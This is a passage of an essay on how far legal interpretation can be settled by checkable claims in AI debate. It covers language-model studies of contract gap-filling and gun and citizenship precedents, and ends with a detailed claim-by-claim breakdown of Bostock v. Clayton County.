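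Arbel and Hoffman, who proposed in 2024 that courts use language models to interpret contracts, took up that challenge in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026). They created a ground truth by taking real contracts and hiding a clause from each. In one dispute, a musician cancels a show after a fall and the booking agency claims its commission anyway. The hidden clause entitled the agency to its commission unless it had been grossly negligent. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose among four answers to the dispute. Members of the public were right about half the time and practising lawyers 59 percent of the time. Language models were right 88 percent of the time, and a second test on 119 other contracts gave almost the same figure.

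This is strong evidence that models can infer what the parties to a contract agreed, though part of their success came from knowing what contracts usually say. In the larger test, the models were right about 94 percent of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual legal or commercial rule, and 60 percent when it did not. Another model had decided which clauses were usual, so this split is approximate. For a standard fee agreement between a law firm and its client, the models did just as well without seeing any of the contract's language.

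The test also works only because the parties had agreed on the hidden clause and written it down. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that the test reveals little about terms on which the parties disagreed. They suggest that the method might extend to statutes, but note that statutory and constitutional law lack a generally accepted aim like that of contract law, which is to give the parties what they intended. Legislators sometimes leave a word vague because they can't agree on anything more precise, and then there may be no agreed answer for a model to recover.

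Choi, a critic of the practice, tested models on 2,000 rephrasings of each of five contract disputes. Arbel and Hoffman reanalysed the results and calculated that GPT-4.1 reversed its answer in at most 3 percent of the rephrasings in two disputes and at most 9 percent in a third. In the other two, its answers were split almost evenly. The defenders' best argument on reliability is Arbel and Hoffman's comparison of models with people on questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich. The typical person's answer was 21 to 23 points from the average human answer on a 100-point scale, while GPT-4.1's was 19.7 points away.

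So a model may be as good a guide to what people think as one person chosen at random. But a survey averages many people's answers. If their errors are independent, the average answer of 30 people would typically be about four points from that of the whole population. A model can't get the same benefit by answering 30 times, because its errors repeat.

Asking several models helps less than it seems to, for a similar reason. The six models in the larger contract test all missed the same five clauses, and all gave the same wrong answer on two of them. The debaters and the judge in an AI debate may also share errors. If both debaters and a third model agree on what "vehicle" ordinarily means, the judge shouldn't count that as three independent opinions.

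A single definition from a model can also hide disagreement among readers. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, warn that models often settle on one meaning for a term that has several legitimate ones. A survey would at least show how readers disagree. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) avoids this problem in its study of 25 questions about what amount is reasonable, such as the hourly rate a charity pays for legal work. None of the questions has one correct number, so the paper compares the full spread of human and model answers.

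A debate can still treat a model's answer as a checkable claim if the claim is narrow enough for the other side to test, such as "This version of this model gave this answer to eight of these nine questions." Arbel and Hoffman suggest that contracts name the model in advance, so that neither party can look for a favourable one after a dispute starts. A debate could fix the model and the list of questions before the debaters learn which side they are on. It should also repeat each question, since *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) found that leading models sometimes changed their answer about which party should win when asked exactly the same question again. The model should be one that anyone can download, because a company can change or withdraw a commercial chatbot before the other side has checked the result.

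In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) argue that judges shouldn't ask chatbots directly what a legal term means. They showed that subtle changes to a prompt, which a judge might make without noticing, could produce opposite answers. They do think models can be useful for finding arguments about meaning that a judge has overlooked, which AI debaters already do. A debater might suggest, for example, that people stop calling a machine a vehicle once it can no longer move. A corpus search or a survey could test that suggestion, so the judge wouldn't have to trust the debater's sense of English.

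## How far can claims about history and precedent be checked?

Suppose a debater in the park dispute argues that towns in the years after the war never interpreted such rules as excluding memorials. The evidence includes an entry in a neighbouring town's minutes, recording that its council put an army truck on a plinth in 1952. A program can confirm that the entry exists and that the debater quoted it accurately. But one entry doesn't establish a pattern, so the debater also has to say which towns to search and how to interpret minutes that never mention a memorial. Even if 30 of 40 towns with the same rule had put up trucks, the judge would still need a reason to think that other councils' decisions affect what this council's rule allows.

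Arguments about constitutions move through the same steps, from documents to patterns to legal lessons, and people who want different outcomes have more room to disagree at each step.

### What "bear arms" meant

In *District of Columbia v. Heller*, Scalia (2008) wrote for five Supreme Court justices that Washington's ban on keeping handguns violated the Second Amendment. John Paul Stevens wrote the main dissent.

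Scalia and Stevens agreed on more than the result suggests. Stevens accepted that individuals can enforce the Second Amendment right, so a debater who said that the dissenters gave it only to the states would be wrong. But he denied that it reaches beyond service in a well-regulated militia, according to Ballotpedia's *District of Columbia v. Heller*. Scalia accepted that the founders wrote the right down because they feared the federal government would disarm the militias. The two justices disagreed about whether that purpose limits the right.

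They also drew opposite conclusions from the same documents. Pennsylvania's 1776 declaration of rights says that the people may bear arms "for the defence of themselves and the state". Scalia took this as evidence that people used "bear arms" for more than soldiering. Stevens replied that the Second Amendment's drafters had such models available and left self-defence out. Both quoted the declaration correctly, and both arguments would pass a support check, because the declaration is some evidence for each conclusion.

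Corpus searches can test claims about how people generally used the phrase. *Freedom Unbound*, which is hostile to the dissent, reports that Stevens found "keep arms" and "bear arms" often referring to military bodies, while Scalia found many examples about self-defence and hunting. Both claims can be true, since "often" and "many" don't specify proportions.

In 2018 the linguist Dennis Baron searched two text collections built at Brigham Young University for "bear arms" and found 281 instances in one and 1,572 in the other. After removing about 350 duplicates, he had roughly 1,500 from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and only a handful did not refer to war, soldiering or organised armed action. The law professors James Phillips and Josh Blackman ran similar searches and also found that the military sense dominated. They found mistakes in both Scalia's and Stevens's opinions but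 still thought Scalia's more convincing.

The searches do weaken one of Scalia's supporting claims. He wrote that the phrase was unequivocally military only when followed by "against", as in "bear arms against the king", but the collections contain plenty of military uses without that word. The searches are also relevant under his own principle of interpretation, because in the excerpt published by the National Constitution Center he starts from the idea that the Constitution was written for voters to understand, and the searches show how voters usually saw the phrase used.

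But the counts can't decide the case. Much of the surviving writing comes from years of war, which probably raised the share of military uses. "Keep arms" is a much rarer phrase, so the searches provide less evidence about it. And a reader in 1791 who usually saw "bear arms" in a military setting might still have understood "the right of the people" to bear them more broadly. I would treat Baron's figure as strong evidence only of how "bear arms" was usually used. A lawyer who accepts all of his classifications can still defend Scalia's result, but not with all of Scalia's arguments.

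### Deciding on the record the parties compile

In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court made historical evidence decisive for gun laws. If the Second Amendment's text covers what a person wants to do, the government must show that its restriction fits the country's historical tradition of regulating firearms. The government usually does this by finding an older law that is "relevantly similar" to the modern one, though it need not be identical. The Court said to compare how and why each law burdens armed self-defence.

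Justice Stephen Breyer objected in dissent that judges are not historians and that lower courts lack the staff for this research. The majority replied that courts could decide each case on the historical record the parties had compiled, without having to resolve historical questions in the abstract.

Litigation over historical gun laws comes close to an AI debate with verified quotations. Each side searches a large body of material that the judge hasn't read, quotes the laws that help its case and attacks the other side's choices. It is usually easy to confirm that an old statute exists and what it says, and Duke University keeps a searchable collection of historical gun laws. But if one state's lawyers search more thoroughly than another's, two courts could reach opposite results about identical modern laws.

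The Court also did not say how many old laws make a tradition. New York offered three colonial restrictions on carrying guns in public, and the majority doubted that three would be enough even if the state had read them correctly. It dismissed some later laws as outliers and some English ones as too old. Debaters could verify every one of these laws and still have no agreed standard for how many are enough.

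Lower courts soon divided over the federal law that bars people convicted of serious crimes from having guns. In June 2023 two appeals courts ruled on the ban within days of each other. The Third Circuit held that the government couldn't apply it to Bryan Range, who had pleaded guilty in 1995 to lying about his income to get food stamps. The Eighth Circuit upheld the ban against Edell Jackson, who had convictions for selling drugs, and said that courts needn't examine the ban felony by felony.

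Both courts knew that early American governments had disarmed groups they distrusted, including Loyalists, Catholics and Native Americans. The Eighth Circuit concluded from this history that legislatures could disarm whole categories of people they judged dangerous or unwilling to obey the law. The Third Circuit answered that distrust of those groups didn't prove that Range belonged to a similar one. More quotations from the old statutes wouldn't have resolved the disagreement, which was about how general a principle to draw from those statutes.

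The Supreme Court addressed this in *United States v. Rahimi* (2024). A Texas court had issued a restraining order against Zackey Rahimi after he assaulted his girlfriend, and federal law banned him from having guns while the order lasted. The Fifth Circuit had struck down that law because it found no close enough historical match. The Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that some courts had misunderstood the method, which was not meant to keep the law "trapped in amber". It requires a modern law to be consistent with the principles behind the historical tradition.

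Roberts relied on old surety laws, which let a magistrate demand a bond from someone whom another person had good reason to fear, and "going armed" laws, which punished people who terrified the public with weapons. Read narrowly, these laws support bonds for people who make threats and punishment for people who menace a crowd. Roberts drew a broader principle from them, that the government may temporarily disarm someone whom a court has found to be a credible threat to another person's safety. The government had argued for an even broader principle, that it may disarm anyone who is not "responsible", which the Court rejected.

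All three versions are consistent with the documents. Justice Clarence Thomas, who had written *Bruen*, dissented alone, partly because surety laws had let people keep their guns. He was right about those laws, and Roberts didn't deny it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but warned that a court could state a principle so generally that the right would mean little. She added that reasonable people will sometimes disagree about how broad a principle should be.

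Checking cannot settle how general a principle to draw. A debater can show that a proposed principle conflicts with an old law, or that it would allow something everyone rejects, but several candidates usually pass both tests. After *Rahimi*, the Supreme Court told the Third and Eighth Circuits to reconsider their cases, and each reached the same result as before.

### The birthright citizenship case

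The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, makes citizens of people born in the United States "and subject to the jurisdiction thereof". In January 2025 President Trump issued an executive order denying citizenship to children whose mothers were in the country unlawfully or temporarily, unless the father was a citizen or a lawful permanent resident. The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Barbara* on June 30, 2026. Roberts wrote for five justices that the Amendment guarantees these children citizenship.

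The result is easy to verify, because the Supreme Court also issued a short formal judgment affirming the trial court, which had blocked the order. A claim about the vote needs more care. Six justices ruled against the order, but Just Security notes that most commentators describe the split on the constitutional question as 5–4. The sixth justice, Brett Kavanaugh, disagreed with the majority about the Constitution but found that the order broke a federal statute. A debater who cited the 5–4 split to show that "four justices thought the order lawful" would therefore be wrong. Thomas's dissent, which Neil Gorsuch joined, defended the order only for children whose parents were not domiciled (did not have their permanent home) in the United States. In a separate dissent, Gorsuch questioned whether the order could lawfully reach children whose parents had settled in the country in defiance of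 immigration law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026).

Roberts set out the premises that he believed the government and Thomas shared with the majority:

- The Amendment's authors meant to build on background principles of the common law, the body of rules that English and American courts had developed through their decisions.
- Under those principles, citizenship depended on allegiance.
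- The Supreme Court had departed from them in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), which denied citizenship to the descendants of slaves, and the Amendment rejected that decision.
- Before American independence, a child born under the English king's protection owed him allegiance from birth, however briefly the parents had been there.

A judge should check even a list of agreed points. Roberts cites pages of Thomas's dissent for each point, but Thomas also writes that the English principle was a rule of feudal servitude, not citizenship. It would be safer to record that both sides accept what the English rule was but dispute whether Americans kept it. Roberts says they did, while Thomas says that citizenship in America followed the parents' domicile. Roberts complains that the government gave several dates for this change and that Thomas gave none.

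The two sides often used the same sources:

| Source | Roberts's majority | Thomas's dissent |
|---|---|---|
| *Lynch v. Clarke* (1844), a New York ruling that a child born to temporary visitors was a citizen | The foremost case before the Civil War, which a congressman called "great" in 1866 | A low-level ruling on a state inheritance law that New York replaced within a year |
| *Ludlam v. Ludlam*, another New York case | The state's highest court relied on *Lynch* in 1863 | That court affirmed a ruling that treated travellers' children as an exception |
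| An 1872 government opinion about a man born in New York to Austrian visitors | He was American by birth | The government concluded that he was not a citizen, because he lived in Austria |
| State Department refusals to recognise citizenship | A departure that began in the mid-1880s | A settled view that dates from the 1870s |

Most of these statements are accurate, and a debate could quickly put each pair side by side. The missing half matters in the Austrian case. The attorney general did write that the man was originally "clothed with American nationality", but the man later lost it. The case therefore supports Roberts on citizenship at birth, but it also lets Thomas raise the awkward question of whether the government may withdraw citizenship when such a child goes home.

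*Ludlam* shows why a quotation must be checked for whose view it expresses. Thomas quotes the highest court as stating that, by the law of nature, "children follow the condition of their fathers." Those words come from *The Law of Nations*, an eighteenth-century treatise by the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel. A debater who used them would have to show that the court adopted Vattel's view rather than just describing it.

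The dispute over the State Department is about a pattern of decisions, and it should be largely checkable. Debaters could list every recorded decision between 1868 and 1898, with its date, the parents' domicile, the result and the reason given. Thomas cites a refusal from 1878. If domicile was the reason for it, Roberts dates the change in practice too late. But Roberts also argues that what officials did after ratification can't override the text, and the list wouldn't test that argument.

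Sometimes a passage remains ambiguous even when everyone has the full text. Senator Jacob Howard, who introduced the clause, told the Senate that it would not include people born in the country "who are foreigners, aliens, who belong to the families of embassadors or foreign ministers". Thomas reads the remark as excluding foreigners. It can equally describe a single group, the foreigners who belong to diplomats' families, and Roberts calls it ambiguous. The commas don't resolve this, and they come from a reporter's record of the speech.

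### What unites the exceptions

The main precedent was *United States v. Wong Kim Ark* (1898). Wong was born in San Francisco to Chinese parents who had settled there, and the Supreme Court held that he was a citizen. It listed exceptions to citizenship by birth: the children of foreign rulers or their diplomats, children born on foreign public ships, children of enemies occupying American territory, and children of members of Native American tribes. The justices of 2026 agreed that such exceptions existed in 1868 but found four different principles behind them.

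| Justice | What the exceptions have in common | Objection in another opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts | The United States had given way to another sovereign's authority or had lost control | Thomas: this doesn't explain why the exception covered tribal members born outside tribal land |
| Kavanaugh | The parents were citizens of another nation, foreign or tribal, and not of the United States | Roberts: Wong's parents were foreign citizens too |
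| Thomas | The parents' permanent home was elsewhere | Roberts: people who move abroad for good usually remain subject to some of their old country's laws |
| Samuel Alito | The child did not owe allegiance solely to the United States | Roberts: Alito needs a special exception for parents like Wong's, who did all they could to become American |

Kavanaugh argued that courts may add exceptions for circumstances that the Amendment's drafters didn't anticipate, if the new exceptions are relevantly similar to the old ones. In support, he quoted the "trapped in amber" line from Roberts's opinion in *Rahimi*. He thought large-scale illegal immigration was such a circumstance.

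Part of that argument can be checked. Roberts points out that English law once ordered Roma people to leave the realm on pain of imprisonment or even death, yet treated their children born there as subjects. He also cites the outcry when Massachusetts deported a poor Irish mother in 1855 with her American-born baby. So there were already parents whom the authorities wanted to remove before 1868. Kavanaugh can reply that there were never as many then as there are now, and a debate could check that too. But a count can't determine how large a change must be to qualify as a new circumstance.

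AILA, an association of immigration lawyers, observes that Thomas and Alito excluded the same children on different grounds, and suggests that the rationale probably came after the result. That inference seems generally unfair, because judges who reach a result honestly may still explain it differently, as Roberts and Kavanaugh did when they both ruled against the order. The disagreement between Thomas and Alito is better evidence that the list of exceptions doesn't itself explain why they are exceptions.

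### What an earlier case decided

Lawyers divide a precedent into the result, the holding and dicta. The result is who won and what the court ordered. The holding is the rule the court needed to reach that result, and lower courts must follow it. Dicta are remarks that go beyond the holding, and later courts may find them persuasive but can disregard them. A program can check the result of *Wong Kim Ark*, but the justices disagreed about its holding in 2026.

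Thomas argued that the holding covers only children of domiciled parents. The 1898 opinion states its question in those terms near the beginning and again at the end, and Thomas counted seven references to residence or domicile in one opening paragraph. Roberts conceded that the opinion often mentions the parents' domicile. He replied that its reasoning is incompatible with a domicile requirement, because the opinion traces an English rule that had no such requirement and finds that the Amendment adopted that rule.

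In 1894 the law professor Eugene Wambaugh proposed a test for such disputes. A reader states the rule the case supposedly stands for, reverses its meaning, and asks whether the court could still have reached the same decision. If it could, the case is not a precedent for that rule.

If the rule "a child born here to temporary visitors is a citizen" were reversed, Wong would still win, since his parents were not visitors. On this test, anything the Court said about visitors is dicta. But removing the rule "the Amendment adopted the English rule of citizenship by birth" would remove most of the reasoning by which Wong won. That rule therefore looks like the holding, and it also covers visitors' children. Thomas could answer that a rule based on domicile would have produced the same decision. The result of the test therefore depends on whether it is applied to what the Court needed to say or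 to what the Court actually relied on. Lawyers disagree about which matters, so a debate shouldn't treat "this was the holding" as a checkable claim whenever the breadth of the holding is at issue.

Checking can still expose inconsistency. Thomas dismisses much of *Wong Kim Ark* as dicta but relies on a sentence from the *Slaughter-House Cases* (1873) stating that the clause excluded children of foreign citizens. That case was about butchers in New Orleans, and in 1898 the Court had already set the sentence aside as unrelated to the question decided. An opponent could verify both facts in minutes.

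The park dispute raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a court once allowed an old tram to stand in another town's park, and mentioned that it had no motor, that children could climb on it safely and that the town had owned it for decades. Debaters can verify all three facts. The truck has a motor, so whether the tram case supports allowing it as a memorial depends on which fact mattered to the court. If the court didn't say, the two sides will supply different reasons and so disagree about whether the cases are relevantly similar.

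Even finding out how later courts have treated a case involves judgement. In 2018 Paul Hellyer, a law librarian, compared the citators Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite. He reviewed 357 pairs of cases in which at least one citator recorded that the later case had treated the earlier one negatively, for example by overruling or criticising it. Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments, BCite missed or mislabelled more than two thirds, and all three made some serious errors.

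The true rates may be worse, because the sample left out any negative treatment that all three citators missed. But Hellyer judged the citators against his own reading of the cases, and some of the errors concern labels, such as criticising a case versus distinguishing it (finding that its facts are too different for it to apply). Citators may also have improved since 2018. Even so, a clean citator report shouldn't count as proof in a debate that a precedent stands. When a citator does flag a case, the debaters should find the later decision and quote the passage that overruled or limited the earlier one.

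### Law-office history

Historians have long accused lawyers and judges of picking the evidence that favours one side and ignoring the rest, which Alfred Kelly called "law-office history" in 1965. Lawyers are supposed to do this for their clients, and AI debaters would do it faster. It becomes a problem when a court adopts the result as an account of the past.

The history in *Trump v. Barbara* came partly from people who wanted a particular outcome. *Three cheers for Barbara* (2026) compares Roberts's account of an 1862 opinion by Lincoln's attorney general with a passage from a brief by the constitutional scholar Akhil Amar. Roberts and Amar both call the opinion a landmark and contrast citizenship by soil with citizenship by blood. The account may still be right, but a debater who cites both the brief and the Court may not have two independent sources. On the other side, Thomas cites scholars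 who support his reading and says that the president's order prompted a wave of new scholarship.

Having an opponent only partly solves this problem, because some evidence helps neither side. A historian might conclude that most people in 1868 had no view about the children of temporary visitors, but neither debater gains by saying so.

William Baude and Stephen Sachs answer the historians in *Originalism and the Law of the Past* (2019). They argue that a court asks a narrower question than a historian does. It needs to know what the law was in 1868, not everything that people then believed or wanted, because past law remains in force until someone lawfully changes it. Lawyers apply old rules to new facts all the time, and Baude and Sachs give the example of yesterday's ordinance against vehicles in the park. When the evidence runs out, a historian can leave the question open, but a court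 has to decide who wins, and it can fall back on burdens of proof and default rules, as it does in any other case.

Asking what the law was at the time is a good answer to the complaint that judges can't do history at all. It also suits a debate, since "New York law in 1860 treated this child as a citizen" is much easier to check than a claim about what Americans thought citizenship meant. It is a weaker answer to the charge that judges use evidence selectively. Roberts and Thomas both asked what the law was in 1868, and each still left out evidence that the other thought important.

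Burdens and defaults settle a case only if the parties agree who bears the burden. Under *Bruen* the government does, so a gap in the historical record counts against the gun law. In *Trump v. Barbara*, Thomas and Gorsuch put the burden on the families who sued, reasoning that a challenge to the whole order must show that it has no lawful application. Roberts doesn't discuss that burden. He reasons that if Congress had meant citizenship to depend on domicile, someone would have said so, yet the word appears in only one speech during the debates on the Citizenship Clause. That silence counts against the government if it has to prove that domicile was required, but in its favor if the families have to prove that it wasn't.

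## What happens when one statutory dispute is broken down completely?

*Bostock v. Clayton County*, which Purushothama and colleagues include among the well-known US cases on ordinary meaning, is a good size for a complete breakdown. The truck on the pedestal is too small an example to show how much of a real dispute checking can settle, and the gun and citizenship cases involve too much history to list every claim. *Bostock* depended on one sentence of a statute, and for the purposes of the appeal the employers didn't dispute why they had fired anyone.

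The three opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020) concern three employees. A Georgia county fired Gerald Bostock, who worked in child welfare, soon after he joined a gay softball league. A skydiving company fired Donald Zarda days after he mentioned that he was gay. A funeral home fired Aimee Stephens, who had presented as a man when it hired her, after she wrote that she would start living and working as a woman. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans firing an individual "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin."

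The Court ruled 6–3 for the employees. Neil Gorsuch wrote the majority opinion. Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Clarence Thomas, and Brett Kavanaugh dissented separately. Gorsuch, Alito and Kavanaugh all say they are applying the ordinary meaning of the words, so a clash between textualists and purposivists can't explain their disagreement.

### Fifteen sub-claims

Suppose two AI debaters argue whether firing someone for being gay or transgender is discrimination because of sex. Much of their argument will concern the but-for test, under which something is a cause if the outcome would have been different without it. An event can have several such causes. If one driver runs a red light and the other fails to signal a turn, each mistake may be a but-for cause of the crash. Gorsuch applies the test by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes.

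The table lists the main sub-claims on both sides.

| Sub-claim | How to settle it | Result | Do Gorsuch, Alito and Kavanaugh accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII bans firing an individual because of that individual's sex | Read the official text | True | Yes |
| Its list of protected traits omits sexual orientation and gender identity | Read the list | True | Yes |
| Dictionaries of the 1960s defined "sex" first in terms of male and female | Look up the unabridged dictionaries | True | Alito does, Gorsuch assumes it for argument's sake, and Kavanaugh doesn't discuss it |
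| The Court had already read "because of" in Title VII as a but-for test | Read the earlier cases | True | Gorsuch relies on it, Alito thinks the choice of test makes no difference, and Kavanaugh doesn't discuss it |
| Sex need not be the only or main cause | Read the statute and earlier cases | True | Gorsuch and Alito do; Kavanaugh doesn't discuss it |
| *Phillips* (1971) treated rejecting mothers of young children, but not fathers, as sex discrimination | Read the decision | True | Gorsuch and Alito do; Kavanaugh doesn't discuss it |
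| *Manhart* (1978) held that an employer can't charge women more for pensions because women live longer on average | Read the decision | True | Gorsuch and Alito do; Kavanaugh doesn't discuss it |
| *Oncale* (1998) held that a man harassed by other men can sue under Title VII | Read the decision | True | Yes |
| Until 2017, every appeals court to rule on sexual orientation had said that Title VII doesn't cover it | Read each decision and separate holdings from dicta | True, but one count needs correcting | Alito and Kavanaugh do; Gorsuch accepts that many federal judges took this view |
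| Bills to add sexual orientation to Title VII date from the 1970s, and none had become law | Search the records of Congress | True | Yes |
| Other federal laws name sexual orientation separately from sex or gender | Search the federal code | True | Yes |
| Few people in 1964 expected Title VII to protect gay or transgender employees | Search records from the time | Very probably true | Alito and Kavanaugh do; Gorsuch doubts only that nobody expected it |
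| Someone fired for being gay wouldn't usually tell friends that it was because of sex | Survey ordinary speakers | Probably true, though no justice cites a survey | Gorsuch and Kavanaugh do; Alito makes a similar claim about readers in 1964 |
| The county would have kept Bostock if he had been a woman attracted to men | Apply the employer's rule | True | Yes, but Alito denies that it reveals the employer's motive |
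| The county would have fired Bostock if he had been a woman attracted to women | Apply the employer's rule | True if the county treated gay men and lesbians alike | Yes |

None of the justices denies any of these claims, though some justices don't address some of them. They also all quote with approval the statement in *Oncale* that what governs is "the provisions of our laws rather than the principal concerns of our legislators". A program would mark that quotation as verified for both debaters.

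Checking would still correct some mistakes. Kavanaugh writes that the first ten appeals courts to consider whether Title VII prohibits sexual orientation discrimination all said no, and that 30 out of 30 judges agreed. Alito treats two of those ten rulings as dicta, which leaves eight courts and 24 judges. He also cites a later ruling by one of those two courts that does address the question. The courts still agreed, but a debater who repeated Kavanaugh's figures would overstate how many courts and judges had decided the question.

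Gorsuch also makes a mistake when he writes that the dissenters offer no alternative account of what the statute's terms mean, singly or together. Alito argues at length that people in 1964 understood discrimination because of sex as unequal treatment of men and women. Gorsuch could reply that this passage describes what the dissenters think the words exclude rather than what the words mean, but a judge should at least see it before accepting Gorsuch's claim.

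### What should stay the same when the employee's sex changes?

The last two claims in the table are both true, but they support opposite results. Each imagines Bostock as a woman. In the first, she is attracted to men, as he was, and keeps her job. In the second, she is gay, as he was, and loses it. The same choice of comparison arises for Stephens, since the funeral home would have kept a woman identified as female at birth but might have fired a transgender man.

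Gorsuch holds attraction to men constant. He imagines an employer with two employees, a man and a woman, who are both attracted to men and are otherwise alike in every way the employer cares about. If the employer fires only the man, his sex made the difference.

Alito replies that this comparison is slanted, because the employer also cares about whether an employee is gay. He adds two more employees, a woman attracted to women and a man attracted to women. The employer fires the gay man and the lesbian, who differ in sex and in which sex they are attracted to. Both are attracted to their own sex, which Alito takes to be the real reason they were fired. He also argues that an employer could reject everyone who ticks a box marked "homosexual" without knowing any applicant's sex. The employees' lawyer had conceded at oral argument that such a case might not be sex discrimination.

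Gorsuch's best reply is the example of an employer who hires only men as mechanics and only women as secretaries. If the employer rejects a woman who applies to be a mechanic, he could say that he objects to people who defy traditional gender roles, and that he would also reject a man who applied to be a secretary. Holding "defies gender roles" constant would make this policy lawful, which nobody accepts. The example shows that a trait defined by reference to sex can hide ordinary sex discrimination, but it doesn't show that sexual orientation is such a trait.

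Alito faces a similar difficulty over race. Lower courts have held that firing someone for being in an interracial relationship is race discrimination, although an employer could apply such a policy to Black and white employees alike. Alito agrees with those courts, but he has to rely on the history of laws against "race-mixing" to explain why, since his method of comparison would by itself favour the employer. A debater can verify both the mechanic example and the race cases, but neither the statute nor the earlier decisions specify which traits to hold constant in a new kind of case.

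### Does the phrase mean more than its words?

Kavanaugh assumes for the sake of argument that firing someone for being gay involves a distinction based on sex in a very literal sense, so his dissent doesn't depend on winning the dispute over comparisons. He thinks courts must follow the ordinary meaning of a whole phrase, which can be narrower than its words suggest. For example, a "cold war" isn't just any war in winter, and a "washing machine" is for clothes. He also says that a ban on vehicles in a park would literally cover a baby stroller, but no good judge would read it that way.

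Gorsuch accepts the general principle, and both he and Kavanaugh cite a 1931 decision that an aeroplane wasn't a "vehicle" under a car-theft law. They disagree about whether the principle applies to this statute.

A program that compared Kavanaugh's phrase with the statute would find no match. He writes "discriminate because of sex", but in the official text fourteen words separate "discriminate" from "because", and several more separate "because of" from "sex". Though Kavanaugh prints the full provision in a footnote, the difference still matters, because "cold war" is a fixed expression that people learn as a unit, while his phrase abridges a long sentence. The omitted words also include "individual", which Gorsuch relies on to argue that an employer can't defend itself by treating men and women equally as groups.

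Kavanaugh supports the narrower meaning with federal statutes, presidential orders and the laws of many states that list sexual orientation separately from sex, though his footnotes include two exceptions, from Wisconsin and Michigan. Gorsuch had already agreed that the concepts are distinct, but argued that firing someone for being gay still requires treating that person differently because of sex. More examples of separate lists wouldn't answer that argument. Corpus searches and surveys, including a study that Alito cites, could provide more evidence of how people use the phrase, but they wouldn't settle whether usual usage limits a law's reach.

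### Do expectations count as part of meaning?

The historical record strongly supports the dissenters on what people expected in 1964. Sodomy was a crime in every state except Illinois, and the federal government could refuse to employ people for being gay. Alito argues that ordinary readers couldn't have understood Title VII to ban private employers from doing what the government itself did. Gorsuch's earliest contrary evidence is a complaint from 1969, followed by a 1973 student article about a similarly worded constitutional amendment and another complaint from 1974.

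Gorsuch denies that this evidence matters when the text is clear. He points out that many accepted applications of Title VII were unexpected too. In 1965 the agency that enforces the law thought separate job advertisements for men and women were acceptable. Some courts held that the law didn't stop an employer from firing a woman who refused his sexual advances. He also asks how many people must foresee an application for it to count as expected, and how soon after the law's passage they must foresee it.

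Alito treats expectations as evidence of what the text meant to its first readers. This is harder to dismiss than a claim that expectations override the text, which he doesn't make, because Gorsuch also says he is looking for the ordinary public meaning of 1964. But Alito's argument requires distinguishing readers who understood the words differently from readers who understood them the same way but hadn't thought through what followed. A 1964 newspaper with no mention of gay employees is consistent with both.

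Kavanaugh partly agrees with Gorsuch. He accepts that the law protects men even if some who voted for it had only women in mind, and he thinks the phrase means the same today as it did in 1964. His argument would therefore hold even if nobody could establish what readers at the time expected.

### What does later silence show?

The House voted in 2007 and 2019 to ban discrimination based on sexual orientation, and the Senate did in 2013, but the two chambers never agreed on the same bill. Alito puts more weight on 1991, when Congress made major changes to Title VII and overrode several court decisions. By then three appeals courts had held that the law didn't cover sexual orientation, and none had held otherwise, but Congress did not override those rulings.

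Gorsuch offers other explanations. Some members may have thought the existing text already covered gay employees, some may have hoped nobody would notice that it did, and others may not have considered the question. Debaters could search the 1991 committee reports for evidence that Congress knew about the rulings and approved of them. Even a clear statement of approval would show only what the 1991 Congress thought about a law that a different Congress passed in 1964.

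Kavanaugh cites the failed bills for a different reason, to show how people use English. He says that for decades almost all of them listed sexual orientation as a separate category, but that they are irrelevant to what Congress intended in 1964. A support check would therefore have to test the bills against the specific claim a debater was using them to support.

### Changing one answer at a time

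We can see how much these open steps matter by holding the fifteen settled claims fixed, starting with Gorsuch's answer to every open step, and changing one answer at a time.

| Change to Gorsuch's answers | Who wins |
|---|---|
| None | The employees |
| Hold sexual orientation constant instead of attraction to men | The employers |
| Give the phrase a narrower meaning than its words | The employers |
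| Limit the law to what readers in 1964 would have taken it to cover | The employers |
| Treat later silence as approval of the appeals court rulings | The employees, unless that approval can override clear text |

Kavanaugh's dissent is close to a real example of a single change. He assumes Gorsuch is right about the literal comparison, declines to rely on what legislators intended, and still reaches the opposite result because of the phrase.

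The test gives a different pattern from the other direction. If a judge starts with the answers that favour the employers on all four steps and changes only one, the employers still win, because either of the other two decisive answers is enough. As a formula:

employees win = attraction held constant AND phrase means its words AND expectations set no limit

Silence doesn't appear in the formula because, on Gorsuch's approach, it can't override clear text. Each of the four steps has two possible answers, which makes 16 combinations, and the employees win in two of them. The answers aren't equally likely, and a judge who reads the phrase narrowly will probably also give more weight to what readers in 1964 thought, so the employees' chance of winning can't be calculated from this count alone.

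Debaters can challenge the formula itself. In the Zarda and Stephens cases, the appeals courts had also accepted an argument about stereotypes. Earlier cases let employees use evidence of sex stereotyping to prove sex discrimination, and the belief that men should be attracted only to women is arguably such a stereotype. If that argument works, the employees could win even with sexual orientation held constant. Alito rejects it because the employer's rule applies equally to both sexes, which returns the dispute to the question of what to compare. Gorsuch didn't need the argument. A debater who adds it changes how the steps combine, and no quotation can establish which version of the formula the judge must use.

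### Why 79 percent verified can leave the whole case open

The dispute as set out here has 19 parts: 15 checkable claims and four open steps. A tool that reported the share of supported claims would give 15 out of 19, or 79 percent. The judge would still have no verdict, because the answer to a single open step can change who wins.

A debater could also easily raise the percentage without making progress. Alito lists more than 100 federal statutes that ban sex discrimination. If a debater added 100 of them as separate sub-claims and every one passed, the verified share would rise to 115 out of 119, or 97 percent, but the same four steps would remain open.

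A more useful report would show the judge whether every reasonable combination of answers to the open steps leads to the same verdict. If it does, the checks are enough to settle the case, however many steps remain open. If it doesn't, the report should list the steps whose answers could change the verdict. In *Bostock*, the judge could then spend less time on the failed bills and more on the comparison, the phrase and the expectations of 1964.

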